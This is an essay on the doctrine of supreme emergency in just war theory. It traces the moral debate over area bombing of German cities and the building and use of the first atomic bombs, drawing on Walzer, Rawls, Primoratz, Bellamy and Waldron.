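# Supreme emergency and the absolute case against building weapons of mass killing

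## The atomic bomb project and the rules of war

Supreme emergency is the doctrine that a community facing a danger both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind may have to break the rules of war, even the rule against killing civilians on purpose. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the standard account of it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and he was thinking mainly of Nazi Germany. The physicists who began work on an atomic bomb in Britain and the United States were also thinking mainly of Nazi Germany, because they feared that German scientists would build one first. Their project raises the question of whether the danger of a Nazi victory, or of a Nazi bomb, could justify working on a weapon that would kill soldiers and civilians alike.

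Some people argue that a supreme emergency can justify building the atomic bomb, terrible as it is. Absolutists hold that nobody may intentionally kill innocent people, whatever the consequences, and that this prohibition also rules out making weapons for that purpose. Pacifists believe all war-making is wrong, including building the bomb.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, in December 1938. Albert Einstein and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb in August 1939, and the letter reached him that October. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum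 on how a uranium bomb could work, which led to the British programme (Reed, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, 2025). The American effort stayed small until September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took command of the Manhattan Project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), by the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that built the bombs, puts the dead at 66,000 in Hiroshima and 39,000 in Nagasaki. Ord gives 140,000 dead within five months for Hiroshima alone.

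### When war may be fought, and how

Just war theory lies between realism and pacifism. Realists deny that morality applies once fighting starts, and pacifists deny that any plausible morality could permit what war involves. Just war theorists try to justify some wars while limiting how anyone may fight them. The tradition is old, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Just War Theory* traces its modern revival mainly to nuclear weapons and the American war in Vietnam.

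The theory has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war. Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, lists its six usual conditions. A state needs a just cause, such as resisting aggression, and the authority to fight for it. It must intend to achieve that cause and have a reasonable prospect of doing so. The good the war achieves must outweigh the harm it does, and there must be no less harmful way to achieve the cause. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct during war and has three conditions: discrimination, proportionality and necessity.

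A war can be justified even when a raid within it is not. Few people doubt that the Allies had a just cause against Germany, but that does not settle which weapons they could justly use or whom they could justly target.

Discrimination, also called noncombatant or civilian immunity, is the rule that belligerents may intentionally attack only combatants and military objects. It can forbid the tactic with the best outcome if that tactic targets civilians. For this reason the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), classes just war theory as deontological, meaning that it holds some acts to be wrong even when they would bring about better results. Without that feature there would be little need for a doctrine of supreme emergency, because someone who judged acts by their results alone would choose the option with fewer expected deaths whether or not there was an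 emergency.

Philosophers dispute how far civilian immunity extends. Walzer holds that soldiers may target only soldiers, and that soldiers who keep to the rules fight permissibly whichever side they are on. A revisionist school led by Jeff McMahan has attacked both claims, as Lazar describes in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (2017). If a person's liability to attack depends on responsibility for a wrongful war, some civilians may be less protected than Walzer supposed, though it is hard to see how a city's children could be liable on those grounds.

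Proportionality and necessity both weigh harm against good, but proportionality compares an act with doing nothing to stop the threat, while necessity compares it with every other way of responding. Suppose an attacker threatens someone's life. Killing the attacker is proportionate, because a life is at stake on each side and the attacker is responsible for the threat. But if a blow to the head would stop the attack just as well, killing is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

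People have to make both judgements beforehand, so they have to weight each outcome by its probability. An act with a one-in-ten chance of killing a thousand people has an expected toll of a hundred deaths. They have to discount the threat in the same way, because it may never materialise. This matters a great deal when people build a bomb against an enemy bomb they have never seen. Lazar adds that few deontologists simply total the deaths, and that most give more weight to harm an agent intends than to harm the agent only foresees.

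### Bombing the factory, bombing the houses

The doctrine of double effect is the traditional form of that last distinction. Two bomber crews might attack the same town. The first aims at an arms factory, knowing that some of the bombs will hit the workers' houses beside it. The second aims at the houses, because its commanders believe that killing families will break the enemy's will to fight. According to the doctrine, the first raid may be permissible but the second is not, even if both kill the same number of people and both crews are equally certain of those deaths beforehand.

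The second crew needs the deaths as a means to its end, and the first does not. If every family had left for the countryside the night before, the first crew would still have achieved everything it set out to do, while the second would have wasted its bombs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* takes a common formulation with four conditions from Joseph Mangan (1949). The act must be good in itself or at least indifferent. The agent must intend the good effect and not the evil one. The evil effect must not be the means to the good one. There must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the evil. The crew bombing houses fails the second and third conditions. The crew bombing the factory satisfies those two but still has to meet the fourth, and destroying a button factory would hardly justify killing a whole street of people. Walzer adds that those who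 foresee that they will kill civilians must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some advantage, to reduce the number killed.

The line between intended and foreseen killing is less clear than the example suggests. Critics raise the "problem of closeness", which is that some harms are so close to an agent's chosen means that calling them side effects seems evasive. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, raises difficulties even for the factory case, where the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had allowed that a bomber might foresee the deaths without intending them. People also disagree about how strict the rule is. The traditional Catholic version absolutely bans killing the innocent as a means, while secular versions often say only that intended killing needs a much weightier justification than foreseen killing, which an emergency could in principle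 provide.

### Why the first atomic bombs were indiscriminate

An indiscriminate weapon is one whose expected use cannot separate combatants from civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, gives a legal definition in *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*. It covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective, attacks by means that cannot be directed at one, and attacks by means whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC's *Indiscriminate attacks* adds area bombardment, which treats several distinct military objectives in a city as a single target.

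None of this was treaty law in 1945. Drafts from 1923 and 1938 would have banned bombing that could not spare the surrounding population, but states adopted neither (ICRC, 2014). The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions made the rule treaty law in 1977, and the ICRC (2020) now calls the prohibition absolute. The case against the bombs of 1945 is therefore primarily moral.

The Manhattan Engineer District found that the explosions in Hiroshima and Nagasaki destroyed everything within a mile except some reinforced concrete frames, and heavily damaged nearly everything within three miles. A circle three miles in radius covers about 28 square miles, and the whole city of Hiroshima covered a little over 26. The best military target on the American list was the Kokura Arsenal, one of the largest in Japan. The planners' minutes, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's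 *Target Committee Recommendations*, give its dimensions as 4,100 feet by 2,000, which is less than a third of a square mile and under a tenth of the one-mile circle of destruction. Even a perfectly aimed bomb would have directed most of its force at whatever stood around the arsenal.

The bomb's heat burned people at the moment of the explosion. Penetrating radiation also injured them within the first minute, nearly all of it within the first second, so nobody had time to reach shelter. The Manhattan Engineer District reported no casualties from lingering radioactivity. As early as 1940, Frisch and Peierls had expected the wind to spread radioactive material and had foreseen large numbers of civilian deaths.

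Hiroshima had an army headquarters and an embarkation port, but its commercial, industrial and residential districts were not clearly separated. Three quarters of its people lived in the dense centre, while the larger factories were near the outskirts. The planners who chose the targets wanted closely packed frame buildings, which would suffer most from blast and fire, extending at least a mile in every direction from the aiming point.

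When senior American officials first discussed targets for the bomb, in May 1943, they favoured a Japanese fleet at anchor in the harbour of Truk rather than a city, as the historian Sean Malloy shows in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare* (2007). They preferred Truk because a bomb that failed to explode would sink in deep water, where the Japanese could not easily salvage it, and not out of concern for civilians. Engineers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, worked that year on an underwater version. They abandoned it in early 1944, apparently because its effects were uncertain and a bomb that burst in the air would be quicker to build.

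Three practical considerations favored a large town as the target. An air burst does little damage to warships or bunkers but a great deal to wooden houses. The aircraft had to release the bomb from about 30,000 feet to escape the explosion, and from that height a crew might well miss a small target. With only a few bombs available, crews could not keep trying until one hit.

Most historians have explained the choice of cities as targets by the precedent of conventional raids, such as the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which killed as many as 100,000 people. Malloy objects that deliberate American area bombing began in late 1944 and early 1945, after the bomb's designers had already come to assume that the target would be a city. He admits that the official record is fragmentary, but his case about the order of events is strong.

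On 28 May 1945 the Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists, agreed "to neglect location of industrial areas as pin point target" and to aim for the centre of the chosen city. Three days later, at a meeting of the more senior Interim Committee, Secretary of War Henry Stimson insisted that they could not concentrate on a civilian area, but he also wanted to make a deep psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. The chemist James Conant suggested a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed. Conant's target fits the factory raid in the example above, but the effect Stimson wanted on the inhabitants fits the raid on the houses. There is a good case that the planners wanted the harm to civilians at Hiroshima for its effect, so "indiscriminate" may be too mild a word for what happened there.

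The Truk proposal also shows that the physics of fission does not by itself make a bomb indiscriminate. A bomb that exploded under a fleet far from any town might have killed sailors and few others. The weapon was indiscriminate because of how its makers designed it and how they expected it to be used.

### Researching, building, threatening and using

Arguments about "the bomb" often conflate four acts that different people performed at different times. Researching a weapon means finding out whether and how it can work. Building it means producing the material and assembling the device. Threatening to use it means telling an enemy that one will do so under some condition, and using it means attacking with it.

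Building the bomb was a far larger undertaking than researching it. Ord puts American spending at $15 million in the first three years of government support and more than a hundred times that in the next three. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and all the scientific work made up only 8% of the cost. Research also committed people to less. A physicist who asked in 1940 whether a bomb was possible might have found, with relief, that it was not, whereas the people building the uranium plants in 1944 were not asking whether it was possible.

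A state can build a weapon without aiming to use it. Frisch and Peierls proposed making the bomb as a counter-threat to a German one, even if Britain never meant to attack with it. Such a threat normally rests on a conditional intention, in this case to retaliate if attacked. Even if it would be wrong to retaliate, it is a separate question whether it is wrong to intend to do so if attacked.

The Americans built the atomic bomb and used it without first making an explicit atomic threat. In May 1944 Norman Ramsey, a physicist at Los Alamos, suggested exploding the first bomb over more or less uninhabited country as a demonstration. His superior, the naval officer William Parsons, thought a desert explosion would disappoint its audience, and the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, agreed. The Interim Committee confirmed on 21 June 1945 that the attack should come without warning,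 according to the US Department of Energy's history on its OSTI website. The Allies' Potsdam Declaration of July demanded Japan's surrender but did not mention a new weapon. Some six million leaflets about the atomic bomb followed after Hiroshima.

Permission for one of these acts does not automatically extend to the next. Someone might think it innocent to research the bomb but monstrous to use it, or might accept threatening to use it to deter Hitler while refusing ever to carry out the threat. Yet the acts were connected, and those who built the bomb could not leave the whole moral question to those who would decide on its use. When Stimson and the Army Chief of Staff, General George Marshall, objected to the plans for bombing cities in May 1945, Parsons's engineers had already given up the underwater bomb more than a year earlier.

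## What makes a danger a supreme emergency

Winston Churchill used the words "supreme emergency" in a memorandum to the British Cabinet in December 1939, just over three months after Britain entered the war. As First Lord of the Admiralty, he wanted the navy to mine neutral Norway's territorial waters because German ships carried iron ore through them. He argued that in a supreme emergency, the letter of the law must not hinder the people defending it.

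Walzer, who quotes Churchill's memorandum at length, correctly dates the phrase to before Germany attacked in the west. Churchill was first asking to override the rights of a neutral state, not the immunity of enemy civilians. Some accounts, including Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, instead trace the phrase to his later case for bombing German cities in 1940.

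Walzer kept the phrase but distrusted Churchill's use of it. He warns that people use words like "emergency" and "crisis" to prepare others' minds for brutality, and that every war gives them occasions to do so. In his chapter on the subject, he tries to establish which dangers count as supreme emergencies.

### Two conditions and a third

Walzer begins with an older plea of necessity, made by the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, on 4 August 1914. Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that German troops had entered neutral Belgium, admitted that this broke international law, and pleaded that "necessity knows no law". Walzer finds a strategic claim in this plea, that Germany could avoid defeat only by going through Belgium, and a moral claim, that Germany had to avoid defeat because it would destroy something Germany could not be asked to give up. He thinks both were false,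 because the route through Belgium was merely the quickest way to beat France, and Germany stood to lose only Alsace-Lorraine and some African colonies.

For Walzer, a danger is a supreme emergency only if it is both imminent and horrifying in kind. A government about to lose a border province faces an imminent danger, but an ordinary one. When a murderous movement is gaining strength in a distant country, the danger may be horrifying, but a government that sees it coming still has time to arm, find allies or negotiate. Neither case meets both conditions, so neither government may attack civilians.

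In practice people tend to judge an emergency only by how close the danger is, since enemies seldom agree about how bad a defeat would be. Walzer's example is Stanley Baldwin, a British politician who said in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that people do not always strike at the innocent to save themselves, and that we often think it their duty not to. He also objects that "defeat" can mean an indemnity and some embarrassment for the leaders, a new government imposed from outside, or the murder of millions. Only defeats at the worst end of that range are bad enough for a supreme emergency. He uses Nazism as the standard, calling the consequences of its victory "literally beyond calculation, immeasurably awful."

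Walzer has more trouble explaining why a community may do what a person may not. Someone whose life is in danger may fight off the attacker but may not kill a bystander to survive. Walzer considers whether a nation differs because it contains more lives than the group it would kill, but rejects this idea because it would give large nations more rights than small ones. He suggests instead that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. He admits he is not sure he can account for the difference. Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, notes that many critics have accused Walzer of valuing communities above the individuals in them.

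Even a close and horrifying danger does not permit attacks on civilians while other means of fighting and winning remain. Bellamy treats this requirement as part of what Walzer means by imminence, that the danger is so near that leaders have no alternative left. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, counts it as a third condition and complains that Walzer passes over it too quickly. Counting it separately is clearer, because a threat can be close and terrible while the defender still has a good army, or when killing civilians would do nothing to stop it. The emergency exemption, the permission to attack civilians deliberately, does not apply in either case.

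### Norwegian waters: too early

Germany depended on ore from Gällivare in northern Sweden. In summer, ships carried it down the Baltic. In winter the Baltic froze, so trains took the ore to Narvik on the Norwegian coast. German ships then carried it south through Norwegian waters, where the Royal Navy could not lawfully attack them. Churchill wanted to mine these waters to force the ships out to sea. He argued that a German victory would be fatal to every small country in Europe, and that small nations should not restrict Britain while it fought for their freedom.

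Walzer finds two arguments mixed together here. The first, which he calls the sliding scale, is that the more just a side's cause is, the more that side may do. He rejects it because the plan would endanger Norwegians, who had attacked nobody. A just cause may strengthen Britain's rights against Germany, but nothing Britain did could reduce the Norwegians' rights. The second argument rests on the emergency itself. Someone who relies on it overrides the victims' rights while accepting that those rights remain in full force, which is why Walzer still calls the act a crime even where he thinks leaders must commit it.

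The second argument also failed on the facts of that winter. Walzer accepts the moral half of Churchill's case, that Europe had to defeat Nazism, but the strategic half was unsound. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, the British were still fully confident in their navy, and the Cabinet was hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. The Cabinet had good reason to think the ore was vital, since Hitler himself told a general that without it Germany would soon be fighting with wooden sticks, but this only made the mining useful, not necessary. The navy laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had been watching months of barely concealed British planning, invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore.

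In Walzer's words, Britain overrode the rule at the first minute rather than the last. The case shows how strict the condition of imminence is. Britain was fighting Nazi Germany, the regime Walzer uses to define a horrifying danger, and France fell within three months. He still insists on judging Churchill by what Churchill could see in the spring, and finds that Britain did not face an emergency then.

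### German cities, 1940 to 1942

On his account, the emergency began with the defeat of France and lasted from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. Britain changed its bombing orders during those two years. A directive of June 1940 required crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command told crews to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942, its orders told them to aim at built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, suggested that raids on working-class districts could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

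Technology had a good deal to do with Britain's decision to bomb cities. British bombers could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that about two thirds of the crews sent out attacked their target. A third of those, or roughly two in nine of all crews sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 78 square miles, three times the area of Hiroshima. Some officers still wanted to treat civilian deaths as a by-product of attacks on factories, which is the reasoning of double effect. Walzer thinks this claim was no longer honest once the study was known, because planners could then foresee that the factory would probably survive.

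Churchill offered the public a different justification, revenge, which Walzer dismisses. He cites a 1941 poll in which about three quarters of people in Cumberland, Westmorland and the North Riding of Yorkshire, which the Luftwaffe had barely bombed, wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45% in heavily bombed central London.

The military argument was more serious. Bomber Command was the only force with which Britain could attack Germany, and Churchill said in September 1940 that the bombers alone provided the means of victory. Walzer does not accept that Churchill could have known this. He asks what a leader should do if the chance of eventually defeating Germany would fall drastically without raids on cities. He calls the choice a wager of a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi triumph. He holds that a leader who has studied the situation,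 taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives without finding any must make the wager, and may still turn out to have been wrong.

Probability is the difficult part of the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that the raids will kill 300,000 people and a Nazi victory would kill 30 million. Someone who counted only expected deaths would approve the raids if they lowered the chance of that victory by more than one percentage point. Walzer refuses to do this calculation. He says he has no idea what the probabilities were, and doubts that different figures would change the moral argument unless they were very different. But if a Nazi victory would be a literally immeasurable evil, any reduction in its probability would seem to outweigh any number of deaths. The limits therefore have to come from the rest of the test: the danger must be near, there must be no other option, and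 the killing must make a large difference to the outcome.

Primoratz rejects the wager for a related reason. He thinks Walzer focuses on how terrible the threat is and neglects how terrible the means are. In his view, leaders may deliberately kill civilians only if they have very strong reasons to believe both that it will work and that nothing else will, even when their own position is desperate. Walzer could answer that nobody in 1940 had such strong evidence or could have got it, so the rule would in practice forbid the killing outright. That would not much trouble Primoratz, who describes deliberate attacks on civilians as almost absolutely wrong. His position is the stronger one, because the people who would die in the raids did not choose to have anyone bet with their lives, and uncertainty about whether their deaths would achieve anything is a reason to spare them.

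### After July 1942

In July 1942 Churchill explained why the emergency was over. He wrote that when Britain was fighting alone, its answer to how it would win had been to shatter Germany by bombing. Since then the Russians had inflicted enormous losses on the German army, and the United States had entered the war with its men and munitions, so other possibilities were open. Walzer concludes that since Britain now had other means of winning, it should have stopped bombing cities and bombed only military targets. Churchill concluded instead that the bombing should continue on an ever-increasing scale.

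Walzer reports that the whole campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured 780,000 more. Far more died after the summer of 1942 than before, so even on his view most of the killing was unjustified. The best-known later raids set off a firestorm and destroyed much of Dresden in February 1945, when the war was nearly won. Biddle, in *Sifting Dresden’s Ashes*, describes how the city lay in the path of refugees fleeing the Red Army. Walzer's figure of something like 100,000 dead is far too high. A commission of historians appointed by the city concluded in 2010 that the raids killed no more than about 25,000 people. Walzer objects to the raids because he thinks the emergency was over, so his objection does not depend on the larger number.

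Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from early 1942, defended the later raids by arguing that they would end the war sooner and save more lives than they took. Walzer doubts this prediction and mentions experts who believe that attacks on oil refineries would have shortened the war more. He also argues that the prediction would not justify the raids even if it were true, because emergency reasoning applies only when the alternative is a disastrous defeat, not when the only questions left are how soon a side will win and with what losses.

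### Hiroshima: "if we don't, we will"

The American argument for the atomic bomb was also about avoiding losses, but the expected losses were very large, and Walzer tries to state the argument at its strongest. Japan had more than two million soldiers ready to resist an invasion. The Americans had suffered nearly 80,000 casualties taking the island of Okinawa between April and June 1945, and almost the whole Japanese garrison of 120,000 had died. According to Walzer, President Truman's military advisers thought an invasion might cause up to a million more American casualties, a figure historians have since disputed. Japanese losses would have been much higher, and the incendiary raids would have continued in the meantime. Stimson thought that if the bomb could prevent all this, nobody in his position could have failed to use it.

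Walzer agrees that several million deaths would be a great evil and that extreme measures to avert them might in principle be warranted. He objects that the Americans themselves were threatening to cause those deaths. In 1940 the British could say that if they did not bomb cities, the Germans would win the war and slaughter their opponents. Stimson's argument amounted to "if we don't do x, we will do y." If the Americans did not use the atomic bomb, they would go on burning Japanese cities and then invade. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, defended the bomb in almost those terms, saying it had killed fewer people than continued incendiary raids would have. Because a government can change its own plans, those plans cannot create an emergency.

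The demand for unconditional surrender was the plan that mattered most. Without it, the Americans might not have needed to invade or use the bomb. Walzer argues that they should never have made this demand of Japan, whose rulers he considers guilty of a more ordinary kind of military expansion than the Nazis were. In his view, defeating them was enough, and by the summer of 1945 the Americans owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation. He says that using the bomb without first trying to negotiate was a double crime.

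Parts of Walzer's argument are open to challenge. Primoratz reports Stephen Nathanson's objection that Japanese atrocities were also systematic and vast, and that a vivid account of them provokes the same horror as an account of Nazi ones. The phrase "more ordinary" is hard to defend if it refers to what Japanese forces did in China. The Americans also would not have caused all the expected deaths, since fighting would have continued in China, where Japan was the aggressor. These points weaken Walzer's comparison between the two regimes but do less damage to his main argument. Japan had lost its navy and could not conquer the United States, so the United States was not fighting to avert a disastrous defeat, though it may have had other justifications for fighting on.

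### One people, or civilised life in general

The political philosopher John Rawls reached the same verdicts as Walzer on Britain and on Hiroshima. Rawls (1995), in *50 Years After Hiroshima*, argues that armies must respect civilians' rights except in times of "extreme crisis". Britain was in such a crisis while it stood alone, and remained in one until Russia had clearly beaten off the first German assault in the summer and autumn of 1941. He allows that the crisis might have lasted until the summer of 1942, but certainly no later than the battle of Stalingrad. The exemption never applied to the United States in its war against Japan. He considers the war effectively over by August 1945, and notes that the Emperor had told his government in June to look for a way to end it. He therefore considers the failure to negotiate a failure of statesmanship, and he condemns the firebombing and the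 atomic bombing as great wrongs.

Most readers have accepted Rawls's statement that he was following Walzer, but the two differ on what has to be at stake. Rawls argues that nobody could allow Germany to win because of the nature of constitutional democracy and its place in European culture, and because of the incalculable evil that Nazism represented for civilised society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he says that leaders may invoke the exemption on behalf of all "well-ordered" societies, meaning those that respect human rights and do not attack others. Neither work rests the exemption on Britain's survival as a nation. Walzer concludes, with hesitation, that a threat to one nation alone could be enough.

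Walzer would allow a small people to attack civilians if nothing else could stop a neighbour from exterminating it, even if the neighbour had no further ambitions. On Rawls's stated grounds, that people might have to accept destruction instead, because civilised life elsewhere would go on. Rawls never discusses such a case, and the one emergency he does discuss threatened Britain and Europe together, so his silence is weak evidence that he would have refused. Still, requiring a threat to civilised life in general fits the rest of his theory. For Rawls, the right to fight at all depends on respect for human rights, and Roberts argues in *War and Peace in The Law of Peoples* that his account of force has more in common with Immanuel Kant's hope for a peaceful federation of states than with Walzer's just war theory.

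Walzer's standard is less settled than his two conditions suggest. Primoratz finds four versions of it in Walzer's writings. From least to most strict, the danger may be a threat to a political community's survival and freedom, the extermination or enslavement of one nation, the same fate for many nations, or the destruction of morality itself. Primoratz rejects the first because a state can lose its independence without anything like a massacre, and the last because people went on thinking and acting morally even in the Nazi and Soviet camps. He also rejects enslavement because an enslaved people may later be freed. That leaves extermination, to which he adds the expulsion of a whole people from its land, since a people driven out loses the setting for its way of life almost as surely as one that is killed. He calls these two "moral disasters" and would permit deliberate attacks on civilians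 only to prevent one of them.

People can check whether a danger meets a narrower standard. Walzer also describes Nazism as a threat to "everything decent in our lives", but someone frightened enough could say that of the stakes in almost any war. The drawback of the narrower standard is that it may exclude Walzer's main example, since Nathanson doubts that Britain itself faced extermination or enslavement in 1940. Primoratz does not try to defend the example, and condemns the entire bombing campaign against German cities.

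### Leaders judge their own emergencies

The people who decide whether an emergency exists are also the people who want to be free of the rules. Bellamy observes that any political leader can make a plausible case that they face one, and if enough of them do, the rules will protect hardly anyone. Nathanson points to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They came nowhere near Walzer's standard, but many Americans would have thought "supreme emergency" described the months that followed, and supporters of Osama bin Laden probably thought the United States threatened everything decent in their own lives.

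Walzer and his defenders reply that a danger does not become a supreme emergency just because a leader believes it is one. Rawls says that it depends on whether certain objective circumstances are present, and that judging this is difficult but not arbitrary. Lund's *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011) defends the doctrine as tightly confined. Primoratz adds that people can misunderstand or abuse any moral rule. The risk that others might later cite their example dishonestly would be a poor reason to tell a people facing extermination that they must not use the only means of preventing it.

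This shows that the test has content, and that a claim to meet it can be false. But Walzer's own cases give little reason to expect that leaders will apply it well. Churchill declared a supreme emergency months before there was one, then continued the bombing for more than two and a half years after he himself had described the change that ended the emergency. He was an experienced and unusually reflective leader, and Rawls notes that he later granted he had carried the bombing too far. Both errors favored doing more than the rules allowed.

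Some philosophers conclude that the rule against attacking civilians should have no stated exceptions, even if the best moral theory contains some. Parsons and Wilson (2020) describe one such argument, by Henry Shue, in their introduction to the essay collection *Walzer and War*. Shue thinks that soldiers, who have to apply rules under great stress and with little information, can reliably follow only simple rules without exceptions. The argument is weaker for cabinets because they have more time, but it still has some force.

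### An unjust enemy could claim one too

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2020) raises a different difficulty in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, where he asks whether the idea applies neutrally, so that enemies could use it as well. Walzer holds that the ordinary rules of conduct in war bind and protect soldiers on both sides. If the emergency exemption works in the same way, an aggressor who loses the war and faces a terrible reckoning could claim permission to kill civilians. Bellamy gives the example of Serb forces in the 1990s, who could have argued that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to the massacre and expulsion of Serbs. He does not find the argument very plausible, but thinks Walzer's doctrine leaves room for it.

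One reply is to restrict the exemption to the side with a just cause. Lund describes it as something Walzer allows to nations fighting a just war. The restriction denies the exemption to aggressors, but it also makes what a side may do in war depend on the justice of its cause, which is uncomfortably close to the sliding scale Walzer rejected in the Norwegian case. And since nearly every government believes its own cause is just, the restriction would exclude few who wanted to invoke the exemption.

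A better reply accepts the neutrality and relies on the requirement that no other means remain. An aggressor can usually avert disaster by ending its aggression, withdrawing or surrendering on terms, and while it can do so it has no need to kill civilians. The case is harder when surrender would lead to the massacre of a people whose rulers began the war. That people's children are as innocent as any others, and if the exemption exists to prevent the extermination of peoples, it is hard to see why this one should be denied it. The same reasoning counts against reserving the exemption for recognised states. Primoratz accepts this criticism, which he takes from the philosopher Tony Coady, and Walzer himself later allowed that a stateless group facing genocide might have a claim. But each extension makes the exemption less rare, and Coady, who thinks it is persuasive mostly because it is rare,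 concludes that nobody should have it.

Waldron's own answer is that Walzer was not proposing a rule for either side. He reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make restraint in war workable have broken down. On that reading, Walzer offers no legal permission that an enemy could also claim. The moral question remains, though, because a leader on either side still has to decide what to do.

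### Killing civilians rarely averts defeat

Bellamy's most damaging objection is practical. In Walzer's wager, a leader must either attack civilians or risk catastrophe, and Bellamy denies that leaders ever face exactly that choice. The way to stop an army from overrunning a country is to fight that army. A state in a supreme emergency needs all its bombs for the enemy's troops and has none to spare for cities. Britain survived in 1940 and 1941 because the Luftwaffe failed to win control of the air over the country. If a German invasion force had been crossing the Channel, burning houses in the Ruhr would not have slowed it.

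Bellamy argues that the choice looked like a dilemma in 1940 because the Royal Air Force had prepared no alternative. Its senior officers had favoured attacks on the morale of industrial populations since 1918. Hugh Trenchard, who dominated the service between the wars, contrasted the army's policy of defeating the enemy army with his own of defeating the enemy nation, though he admitted that he was unsure bombing would succeed. In lectures between 1931 and 1934, the officer John Slessor proposed instead using aircraft against an enemy army's supply lines, communications and headquarters. American airmen attacked supply lines with great effect before the Normandy landings in 1944. If Slessor's view had prevailed earlier, Churchill would have had more options.

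Bellamy would give leaders in an emergency a good deal of freedom, but he would not let them attack civilians deliberately. They could order pilots to fly above the reach of anti-aircraft fire and send more of them to make up for the lost accuracy. They could also accept almost any number of unintended deaths around an important military target. He would even permit small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops. He expects that fewer civilians would die under these rules but concedes that he cannot prove it.

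Bellamy's evidence on the bombing is mixed. He notes that German production in July 1944 was more than three times its February 1942 level. This doesn't show how much higher production would have been without the raids, and almost all of the period it covers is one in which Walzer agrees the bombing was wrong. Bellamy also makes the wider claim that it is hard to recall a single war won by killing civilians. Japan is the obvious objection, since many people credit the atomic bombs with its surrender. But the United States was not facing defeat in 1945, so even if they are right, Japan is not a case of a country saving itself by killing civilians.

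A defender of Walzer can accept nearly all of this, because Walzer's test already requires that the killing be necessary. If attacks on cities do not avert defeat, no leader may order them, and the doctrine loses an example but still stands. It would then be a permission that nobody has yet been entitled to use, which is less than Walzer set out to defend. Bellamy's argument also rests largely on conventional bombing, which was slow and inaccurate and left an enemy time to recover. The argument is weaker when applied to a weapon that can destroy a city in a single attack, and it has little bearing on one that a government holds to deter an enemy from using its own.

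## Whether Nazi victory, or a Nazi atomic bomb, met the test

In August 1945 the American critic Dwight Macdonald asked why the atomic scientists had accepted the assignment of making the bomb. His answer was that they saw themselves as specialists and technicians, "not as complete men". Walzer disagrees. He argues that nobody assigned the scientists the work, and that they sought it out and pressed it on Roosevelt because they were complete men, many of them refugees who knew what a Nazi victory would mean for the countries they had left. In his view, moral anxiety drove them more than scientific fascination did. In November 1944 the Allies discovered that German scientists had made little progress. Walzer writes that this "ended their own supreme emergency, but it did not end the program".

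Walzer dates the end of the emergency to the summer of 1942 for Britain's bombers, but to more than two years later for the scientists. He does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the scientists feared both that Germany might overrun Europe with ordinary weapons and that it might become the only country with an atomic bomb. These dangers began and ended at different times, and an Allied bomb could have countered only the second.

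### Conquest by ordinary arms

Walzer uses a Nazi conquest of Europe to define the horrifying kind of danger, a threat that was imminent from the fall of France until the summer of 1942. But an act that breaks the rules can meet an emergency only if it takes effect before the emergency ends. British bombers could reach Germany the same night, while an atomic bomb took years to build. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, estimate that the Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start in August 1942 to produce four bombs. Roughly three years of basic research preceded it.

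Even if Britain and the United States had launched the full project on 22 June 1940, the day France signed its armistice, and had needed no preliminary research, their first bombs would have been ready around the summer of 1943, a year after the danger of conquest had receded. The real project started later, with Groves taking command in September 1942, two months after Churchill wrote that other ways of winning had opened up.

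Nobody in 1940 could have known that the war would turn against Germany. Someone might have wanted a bomb to free a Europe that Germany had already conquered. Since a Nazi empire would have gone on killing, this reason is closer to Walzer's argument than it first looks. But it was a plan for the distant future, and nobody in 1940 could have said that no other means would be available by then.

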